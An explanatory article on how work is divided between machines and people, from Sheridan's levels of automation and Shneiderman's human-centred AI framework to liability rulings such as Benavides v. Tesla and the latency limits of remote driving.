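# Autonomous systems versus supervisory control, and teleoperated devices versus simulated teammates, in human-centred AI applications

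## The two contrasts and the terms they use

The terms autonomous system, supervisory control, teleoperated device and simulated teammate describe four ways of arranging work between a machine and the people who use it. An autonomous system chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal, within limits that people set. Under supervisory control, a person sets the goals, monitors progress and can intervene, while the machine handles the detailed actions. A teleoperated device moves under a person's remote control. A simulated teammate communicates and coordinates with people much as a human colleague would. The terms come largely from engineering and human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Designers of robots, vehicles, medical devices and software now use them to debate how much an AI product should do without a person.

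The four terms would mean different things for a small robot that carries meals along the pavement from a restaurant to nearby homes and finds its usual route blocked by scaffolding. As an autonomous system, the robot works out a detour and takes it, and nobody at the company needs to know. Under supervisory control, it still drives itself, but an employee in a control centre follows a dozen robots on a map, sees this one slow down, and can stop or reroute it. As a teleoperated device, it has hardly any driving software, so the employee watches its camera feed and steers it round the scaffolding with a joystick. As a simulated teammate, it has a name and a voice, and it tells the kitchen staff that it is running late and asks one of them to hold the next order.

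These versions can overlap. Either route-planning software or an employee with a joystick could be steering a device that has a name and a voice.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, drew the two contrasts in a 2020 paper, *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals*. One goal of AI research, in his account, is to emulate people: to understand human abilities well enough to build machines that perform tasks as well as people do, or better. The other is to apply AI methods in products and services that many people will use. Shneiderman thought both goals legitimate. The trouble he saw was that developers with a product to build borrow assumptions from emulation research, and he found this mismatch in four places. Each gives a pair, with the emulation design first:

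- intelligent agent or powerful tool
- simulated teammate or teleoperated device
- autonomous system or supervisory control
- humanoid robot or mechanoid appliance, meaning a machine that looks like a machine, as a dishwasher does

The two middle pairs, covered here, bear most directly on who controls a machine while it works. Shneiderman expected application developers to favour the second design in each pair, partly because people, not machines, are responsible for the results. In a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Human-Centered AI*, he predicted that "supertools" and "active appliances" would win out over teammates and partners, and that teleoperated drones and surgical devices would become more common.

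Other researchers in the same tradition distinguish less sharply between tools and collaborators. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes current AI systems as both tools and possible collaborators, and reports continuing debate over which they should be. Xu accepts collaboration provided people keep the leading role and the final authority.

### Autonomy, supervision and teleoperation

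The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy fairly strictly. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows prescriptive rules without deviation is only automated. By this test, a delivery robot that follows a fixed route and stops at every obstacle is automated, but it would be autonomous if it composed its own detours.

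The Board added that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it sometimes preferred to speak of "autonomous capabilities". This wording is worth keeping because a delivery robot can be autonomous in avoiding pedestrians but not in choosing whom to deliver to.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds no clear division between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. It lists three things that move a machine along the range from automatic to autonomous: how often it needs an operator, how well it carries out tasks in an uncertain environment, and how responsive it is across the operational decisions its mission requires. A robot could score well on one and badly on another. For example, a robot that copes badly with uncertainty might still go a whole day without an operator if it works on an empty campus where nothing unexpected happens.

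Teleoperation has an older and more settled meaning. Sheridan (1989), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described it as extending a person's ability to sense and handle things through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). Any machine that steers needs a control loop that repeatedly senses its position, compares that with where it should be, and corrects the error. In direct teleoperation, a person closes this loop by watching through a camera and steering the wheels remotely. In supervisory control, a computer closes the loop, and the person programs the computer from time to time while continually receiving information from it. If the radio link fails for two seconds, the teleoperated robot has no driver during that time, while the supervised robot continues along the pavement.

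Engineers nonetheless often use "teleoperation" for all remotely controlled machines, including those with a computer in the loop. The overlap has a history in undersea work in the 1970s, which needed manipulator arms at depths where human divers were reaching their limits. With a laboratory arm at MIT, one operator could switch between teleoperation and supervisory control within a single job. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm onto the nut by hand and recorded the position. The computer then repeated a cycle of gripping, turning and pulling until the resistance dropped, which meant that the nut was free, and returned control to the operator. The operator could also take back control at any point before then.

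Supervisory control also overlaps with autonomy. Between interventions, a supervised robot that plans its own detours meets the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy. The only difference between the two arrangements may therefore be whether someone is monitoring the robot and can redirect it. If the delivery company closes its control centre, its supervised robots become autonomous systems even though their software is unchanged.

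### Ten levels and four stages

Researchers have long tried to order these arrangements on a single scale. The most influential attempt is Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. The table below condenses these levels and applies each to the robot at the scaffolding.

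| Level | What the computer does | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a way round unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen shows every detour |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three shortest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits for a click, then goes |
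| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot goes after ten seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot goes and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The robot goes, and the operator can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The robot goes, and its software reports only some detours |
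| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The robot goes, with no report and no means of objecting |

Levels 5 and 6 differ little in their definitions, but the difference is large in practice. If the operator is away, a robot at level 6 sets off, while one at level 5 stays where it is. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same authority to act and differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines at least two quantities, the power to choose and the supply of information.

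Direct teleoperation belongs at level 1. Level 5 is what designers of software agents call an approval gate, where the agent must wait for consent. Supervisory control fits best at levels 6 and 7, since a supervisor who hears about events only on request, or at the computer's discretion, is poorly placed to intervene. The simulated teammate has no level of its own, because the scale ranks machines by their authority and not by their manner. A machine with a friendly voice could operate at level 2 or at level 9.

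In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a second scheme, which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. The delivery robot might gather and analyse information without human help, since its sensors measure the scaffolding better than an employee watching a video feed could, then wait for the employee to decide on the detour, and then drive it alone. A single number from one to ten would describe this robot badly, because its level of automation differs between stages. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An employee who only approves detours, for example, probably knows less about the street than one who steers.

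The scales drew criticism, including from Sheridan, one of their creators, who remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, and in briefing slides it recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its efforts to define them. Levels nevertheless remained in use, and the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted six for cars, ranging from fully manual to fully automated driving.

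### Human control and automation as separate quantities

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to any single scale running from human to computer control, however many levels it has, because it implies that a designer who adds automation must take away human control. He included his own earlier textbook writing in this criticism. He argued that the four stages refined the scale but still implied that full automation was the goal. This is a little harsh on Parasuraman and colleagues, whose stated purpose was to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

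Shneiderman's alternative uses two axes, one for human control and one for automation, each running from low to high. A design can therefore be high on both.

His examples are mostly familiar objects. A phone camera is high on both automation and human control. It sets the aperture and focus, steadies the image and adapts to the light, while the user frames the picture and chooses the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct it. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control because a crash leaves no time to intervene, so its makers must design and test it carefully beforehand. A piano is low on automation and high on human control. The player produces every note, and a piano that helped too much would defeat the purpose of playing, which is to master something difficult. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are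 low on both.

Shneiderman also counts the lift among designs that combine the two. The passenger calls it, selects a floor and watches its progress on a display. The machinery coordinates several cars, keeps the doors shut between floors and has triply redundant protection against a fall. Firefighters and removal crews have an override.

Shneiderman says the goal is "often, but not always" the upper-right quarter, where human control and automation are both high. Predictable tasks can be done with little human control, as gear changes are in a car with automatic transmission. Where designers understand a task poorly and its circumstances vary, he wants high levels of both control and automation. This seems to apply to a pavement with scaffolding, dogs and wheelchairs on it.

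The framework is easiest to judge by comparing designs with the same function, as Shneiderman did with pumps that give hospital patients pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump selects the dose using body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, but locks the trigger for six to ten minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours. His preferred pump keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and gives the patient the reasons for the limits. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these pumps.

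Placing a real product on the chart takes judgement, and careful readers disagree. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes, beside an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting, but Shneiderman cites spell-checking as a feature that designers have carefully built to preserve the user's control. He presents surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control over an incision, whereas *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of his later book in Issues in Science and Technology, puts operations with the da Vinci surgical robot under high human control and low automation. Even the lift's position is debatable, since its passenger makes one choice and nearly all the others are automated. Shneiderman acknowledged that objective measures of control and autonomy are lacking and named them as a direction for research.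 Until such measures exist, designers can use the chart to think of options but not to settle whether one product gives people more control than another.

There is also a logical objection. If the supervisor of the delivery robot wants it to wait at the kerb and the software selects "cross", the robot can do only one of these. A person and a machine cannot both have final authority over the same decision, so more authority over it for one means less for the other, as the old scales assume.

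Shneiderman replies that the user and the software can control different decisions. In a TechTalks interview that appears in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, he said that designers can automate some tasks heavily while preserving "high levels of human control for creative and personal preference tasks". The camera fits this description well because its software makes the final decision on the exposure of thousands of pixels, while the user decides what to photograph. Automation can even give users more control, in the sense of getting the result they wanted, because someone who had to set the aperture by hand in failing light might get no usable picture.

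This answer largely succeeds, and it also makes the two schemes less opposed than Shneiderman suggests. A product involves many decisions, each with its own place on the one-dimensional scale. The product can be high on both of his axes when the person makes the decisions that matter to them and the machine makes the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues had already moved in this direction by allowing each stage its own level of automation.

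But some decisions cannot be divided between a person and a machine. If a patient in pain requests morphine four minutes after the last dose, the pump is designed to override the request and withhold the drug. Aircraft makers give the machine the same priority when they install an interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Speed can also take a decision away from people. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that autonomous systems may operate faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible. A person can then exercise control only in advance, by setting the conditions under which the machine acts.

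Most of the control of the delivery robot is easy to divide. The customer chooses the address, the supervisor chooses which streets are open to the fleet that day, and the software controls the wheels. At the kerb, the designer still has to decide whether the supervisor or the software has priority. One option is to let either of them stop the robot but require both to agree before it moves. This works where standing still is safe, but not when the robot is halfway across the road.

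## Why developers keep a person in control, and when they do not

In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman wanted people to stay in control partly because only people and organisations can answer for harm. If a delivery robot stops halfway across the road and a cyclist swerves into a parked van to avoid it, the cyclist will want someone to pay for the damage, but the robot has no money and no licence to lose.

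Someone must be responsible for a robot, but they need not supervise it while it operates. A carmaker is responsible for a faulty airbag even though nobody controls the airbag as it inflates. A developer can therefore either have a person supervise the machine or remove the person and accept responsibility as a company. The choice depends partly on cost, the law and who would take the blame after an accident. On blame, the developer's interests can differ from everyone else's.

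### People who take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to the nearest human operator when an automated system fails. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of the main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Another tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls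 what the other was doing. The angle between the wings and the air then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew, the pilots' training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets focused on the pilots in their headlines. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

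Elish traces the pattern to regulation as well as to the press. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it gives that time but hands over a confusing emergency, it has still met the standard, so any failure is officially the pilot's.

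The operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, were in a similar position. They made a serious mistake when they shut off emergency pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. But no instrument showed them directly how much cooling water the steam generator held, and the tank from which they had to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the plant running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

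Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a fault except their patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the cause. Operators seem most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and when they have visibly done something wrong.

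Both conditions applied in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Television stations repeatedly showed video of this, and within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Uber soon settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

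A handful of famous accidents cannot show how common this is, and Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators had also made real mistakes. Still, a company has an incentive to put someone in a supervisor's seat, whether or not that person could prevent an accident, because doing so may reduce the company's own exposure. The job can be demanding. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its 2026 rules, requires a test driver to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the automated system, and to be able to take over immediately. Few people can keep that up for a whole shift in a car that nearly always drives well.

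### How the law assigns responsibility

Several recent laws try to place responsibility closer to whoever has control.

California finalised its new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. They distinguish a remote driver, who drives the vehicle from a distance, from a remote assistant, who helps in other ways while the vehicle drives itself. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, the state first proposed a special permit for both jobs but later required one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence, and both groups must meet training standards. The DMV also rewrote the two definitions to match the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard after companies objected to its earlier wording.

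The distinction affects design, since a company avoids the permit if its remote staff only give advice. It also affects who receives police notices. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer even if a remote assistant gave the car poor advice, so the assistant is less likely than a safety driver to become a moral crumple zone. The manufacturer must report the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others.

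Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, legal responsibility for driving depends partly on whether a person has to monitor the car. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver fails this test, and its driver remains responsible. When the government authorises a car that passes, it also names a company responsible for how the car drives. The person at the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", who does not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously by itself. The user must still insure the car, and must take over if it gives a proper warning with enough time to respond. If a robotaxi has nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of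 2027.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victims of a crash that the car causes, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. So an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software had a bug.

The European Union regulates oversight and compensation separately. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the Act, organisations that use such systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. This answers part of Elish's complaint, because a person with authority to stop the system has more than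 nominal control. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is the identification of people from biometric data, such as faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Cars are mostly outside Article 14 because the EU approves vehicles under separate legislation.

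The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a third party contributed to the harm. A developer therefore cannot reduce what it owes an injured pedestrian by arguing that a supervisor should have intervened, though it can still argue that the product was not defective.

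### The verdict against Tesla

American courts have started to apply older product law to the same problem. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

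In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) put the total compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. If the European directive had applied, the victims could have claimed the full compensation from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. They probably would not have received punitive damages.

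The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards. A geofence, or software boundary, would have disabled Autopilot on that road and limited it to roads where supervision was easier. A camera would have checked that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking would have responded to obstacles outside the car's lane. If the verdict stands, a manufacturer that relies on a human supervisor can be liable for doing too little to support that person.

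Business and insurance groups have asked the federal appeals court to reverse the verdict. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop suddenly for hazards that do not exist, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. The point about false braking is fair. The claim that the other safeguards were not customary is weaker, since Cadillac had sold a car with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways since 2017.

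A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla maintains that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of compensatory damages, which would cut the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs calculate the limit from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would leave the award unchanged. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

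### The cost of rare cases

Some situations are too rare to be worth automating. Day to day, this is a more common reason for developers to keep a person involved than liability, which matters after something has gone wrong.

Suppose a robotaxi company runs 1,000 trips a day and ten of them get stuck, perhaps behind a fallen branch or beside a badly parked lorry. The company could send a crew to each stuck car, try remote help before sending a crew, or pay someone to watch every trip from start to finish. The prices below are invented.

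| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| A crew for every stuck car | 10 × $300 | $3,000 |
| Remote help, which settles nine cases, and a crew for the tenth | (9 × $2) + $300 | $318 |
| A person watching every trip | 1,000 × $10 | $10,000 |

The $318 leaves out the failed remote attempt, which would bring the total to $320 if it also costs $2. Nearly all the money goes on the one car that needs a crew, so the success rate of remote help affects the daily cost much more than its price does. Doubling the price of the nine successful calls would add only $18, whereas the daily cost would rise to $1,510 if remote help settled only five of the ten cases.

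Engineers could instead improve the software so that fewer cars get stuck. Halving the number would save $159 a day, or about $58,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one engineer. A company with 100,000 trips a day and the same prices would save $5.8 million a year, which might justify the work. A small fleet can therefore have good reason to keep a person for cases that a large fleet would automate.

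Some rare cases will remain however large the fleet grows. The robotaxi company Waymo accepts in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that nobody can find every unusual situation on the road. Its cars drive so far that they encounter one-in-a-million events every week.

Watching every trip costs more than thirty times as much as remote help. If watchers only freed stuck cars, they would be worth the expense only when almost a third of trips got stuck. The main reason to use them is to prevent crashes. In the example, watching costs an extra $9,682 a day, so if a serious crash costs $10 million, the watchers have to prevent one about every 1,030 days, or roughly one in every million trips. Untested software may well crash more often than that without a person to intervene, but mature software may not, in which case the watchers cost more than they save. The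 savings also depend on the watchers being alert enough to intervene in time.

### Products that behave as people expect

Customers have their own reasons for wanting control. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, observes that successful products let people choose how much automated help they want, as when drivers decide whether to use automatic parking. He asks whether people would buy a car that could not go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. Such a car would save many lives but would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

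A product that acts unexpectedly can be worse than one that does less. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it, and its driver may then switch the feature off. Shneiderman cites Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people, as the deadliest case of excessive automation. Expectations also matter in law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief explains that one of Florida's two tests for a defective product is whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect.

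People can also find a fully automatic product predictable. According to Shneiderman, early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and drivers did not widely accept them until after decades of refinement. This suggests that customers mainly want to know what a machine will do next, and that a manual control is most useful to them while they are still unsure.

### The case for removing the person

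Drivers can be too slow to brake, just as they are too slow to trigger an airbag. At 40 miles per hour a car covers almost 60 feet in a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to notice a pedestrian and brake has used up nearly 90 feet. Elish cites the expectation that the Volvo in the Tempe crash would have stopped before it hit the pedestrian if Uber had left the car's own emergency braking on. Uber had in effect replaced a fast automatic safeguard with a slow human one. Aircraft software also blocks stalls automatically because a pilot may react too slowly. Elish criticises how blame falls on pilots but accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

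Some AI is also too slow to control a car from moment to moment. Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to make sense of unusual scenes, but faster software drives the car. A separate onboard system checks every path that the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the unsafe ones. This system does part of a human supervisor's job, faster than any human could.

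Removing the driver saves labour and also lets a lorry run for more hours a day. Federal rules limit an American lorry driver to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break. Autonomous lorries need no rest breaks, and industry representatives quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) expect them to run for nearly 24 hours a day. That could roughly double the distance an expensive vehicle covers. Keeping a supervisor in the cab would remove most of this benefit, because the supervisor would also need rest.

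Waymo also objects to keeping a driver because it believes a company cannot reach full autonomy by gradually improving a driver-assistance system. It calls that route "a false summit", a peak that climbers mistake for the top of the mountain. One reason it gives is that a person in the car may unconsciously smooth over new situations. For instance, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street might ease off the accelerator before the software reacts. The log then shows an uneventful trip, and the engineers never learn whether the car would have slowed down by itself.

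Removing the driver also changes what developers have to build, because the car must handle the hardest cases, which an assistance system can leave to the driver. Waymo therefore combines cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so that one can compensate for another. This reasoning goes back a decade. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does all the driving except in the most difficult situations.

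Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would reward its own head start in testing and driving data. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) reads the argument as a rebuke to Tesla, which trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible.

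Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, which is strong evidence that its approach works but much weaker evidence that Tesla's cannot. Waymo also put people behind the wheel in its early tests, as California still requires at the first stage, so its objection must be to selling supervised driving as a product and expecting autonomy to emerge from it. Tesla has begun to run some robotaxis without a supervisor on board, though over a tiny fraction of Waymo's distance. If Tesla reaches a similar scale with a similar safety record, Waymo's objection will have been wrong.

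### Shneiderman's prediction and the products of 2026

In 2020, Shneiderman expected application developers to prefer supervision and remote operation to full autonomy, and this holds up well for the cars that people buy. Contrary Research reports that several assistance features that leave the driver in charge, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, had reached 90% of the new car market in 2023. Tesla's most advanced system has the word "supervised" in its name. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business at the end of 2024 and turned to driver assistance. In surgery, surgeons still guide the da Vinci robot's instruments themselves.

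The prediction is less accurate for robotaxis, where automation has quickly moved into some tasks that seemed to need people. In 2022 Shneiderman listed encounters with emergency vehicles as requiring full human control, because a driver might have to follow a police officer's hand signals. By August 2026 Waymo was using vision-language models to help its cars interpret such signals. Robot vacuum cleaners have cleaned floors unsupervised for years, because their worst failure is usually getting stuck under a sofa.

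Waymo's remote staff give advice when a car sends a request, whereas a supervisor follows the machine's progress. Shneiderman could still call these staff supervisors, but if any human involvement counted as supervision, no product could count as evidence against the prediction.

The difference between cars for sale and robotaxis probably has more to do with who pays for the supervisor. A robotaxi company pays for every minute that an employee spends watching and has no driver in the car to share the blame, so it has a strong reason to remove the person as soon as the software allows. A carmaker's customers supervise for free and, under ordinary traffic law, take most of the responsibility, so the carmaker has little reason to remove them from that role unless they will pay for the change. The Benavides verdict would change these incentives if it survives the appeal, because carmakers would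 then have to spend money on making their customers' supervision effective or risk paying damages when it fails.

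## Direct remote operation of a machine

A person in an office can still steer a vehicle that has no driver on board, such as a teleoperated delivery robot. The operator must see enough of the pavement in time to steer.

### One command round the loop

Suppose the robot is edging past the scaffolding when a dog on a long, thin lead crosses its path. The operator has to notice the lead, decide to stop and get that command to the wheels.

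The cameras on a remotely operated machine miss part of the scene. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) assumes a car with three cameras, two facing forwards and one back, each covering 90 degrees. At least a quarter of the surroundings is then out of view, and the operator cannot look round to see it. A single camera also lacks the depth perception that two eyes give, so the operator has to judge distance from size and perspective. It also does not pick up the jolt of a wheel against a kerb.

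Software then compresses the video, because a mobile network cannot carry all the data. Three cameras with 640 by 480 pixels each, at 20 images a second and 24 bits per pixel, produce about 440 megabits per second. Neumeier's minimum for sending three such views is 3 megabits per second, so compression has to remove more than 99% of the data. Much of what it removes is repetition that nobody would miss, but it also removes fine detail, such as a thin lead against grey paving.

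*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) puts the average 4G connection at 3 to 8 megabits per second, which leaves little capacity to spare. Most of the delay comes from outside the network. In an earlier test that the paper cites, switching from a cable to 4G added a median of 36 milliseconds, while the total delay from camera to screen was 150 to 200. The camera, compression and screen accounted for most of the rest. Connections are also worse than average on some stretches of road, and measurements over about 5,200 kilometres of driving showed that mobile networks vary too much for remote driving to be dependable at all times.

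The screen also limits what operators can perceive. Robots can carry touch and force sensors, but their readings are hard to convey through a screen or loudspeakers, as Rea and Seo (2022) point out in *Still Not Solved*, a review of teleoperation research. Extra cameras do not always help, because people can attend to only so much at once. Even expert teams with several specialists per robot struggle with basic collision avoidance.

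The operator may take a second or more to notice the lead and decide to stop, which is longer than any other step. Poor pictures add to the delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an experiment in which heavy compression significantly slowed operators' reactions.

Sending a steering command every 10 milliseconds takes 0.25 megabits per second, a twelfth of the minimum for video. But a command to stop may arrive late or not at all, so even a teleoperated robot needs one piece of automation, a rule for what to do when it receives no commands. If the command does arrive, the brakes take a moment to act, and the operator finds out whether they worked only when the next pictures arrive.

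According to *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), delay and a poor sense of the surroundings give remote drivers a high workload, which makes errors and accidents more likely.

### Distance travelled during the delay

A moving machine covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay.

| Speed | 0.1 s delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.7 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 3.1 m |
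| 30 mph | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 9.4 m |
| 65 mph | 2.9 m | 8.7 m | 20.3 m |

These distances add to the distance the machine travels while the operator reacts. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking at 30 mph, the car travels 20 metres in that time, or 24 metres if the driver is remote and has a 0.3-second delay. The same delay would make the delivery robot, at walking pace, roll about 40 centimetres further.

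For steering, the relevant delay is the round trip, because pictures have to reach the operator and a command has to return before the machine responds. Companies usually quote the one-way delay, which is roughly half as long.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the delay between their vehicles and their remote staff. The table uses the figures in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Its last column doubles the one-way delay or, where a company gave delays for both directions, adds them.

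| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Approximate round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not reported | 300 ms |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not reported | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported | 380 ms |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | – |
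| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported | – |

Motional's figures show why doubling is only approximate. The companies may also have used different start and end points for their timings. Waymo defines its figure as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, which may exclude the time for compression and display.

Most of these remote staff only advise a vehicle that drives itself, so delay is less dangerous than the table might suggest. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's lorries accept no remote steering or braking, and if nobody answers, they carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road. Waymo says it avoids remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to delay. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff remotely drive cars in service, gave no figure for delay.

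Markey's office warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, based on a simulator study with 28 participants. The study, *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), tested delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks that included parking, a double bend and a course of traffic cones. A delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in the harder tasks, especially among the cones, but often coped in simple tasks or at low speed.

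"Dangerous" is therefore a little strong. But the warning is too mild in one respect, because the office compares it with one-way delays. A driver in a simulator experiences the round-trip delay, from turning the wheel to seeing the car turn, so round-trip figures are the fairer comparison. By that measure, Waymo, Nuro and Motional would all reach or exceed 300 milliseconds if their staff tried to drive.

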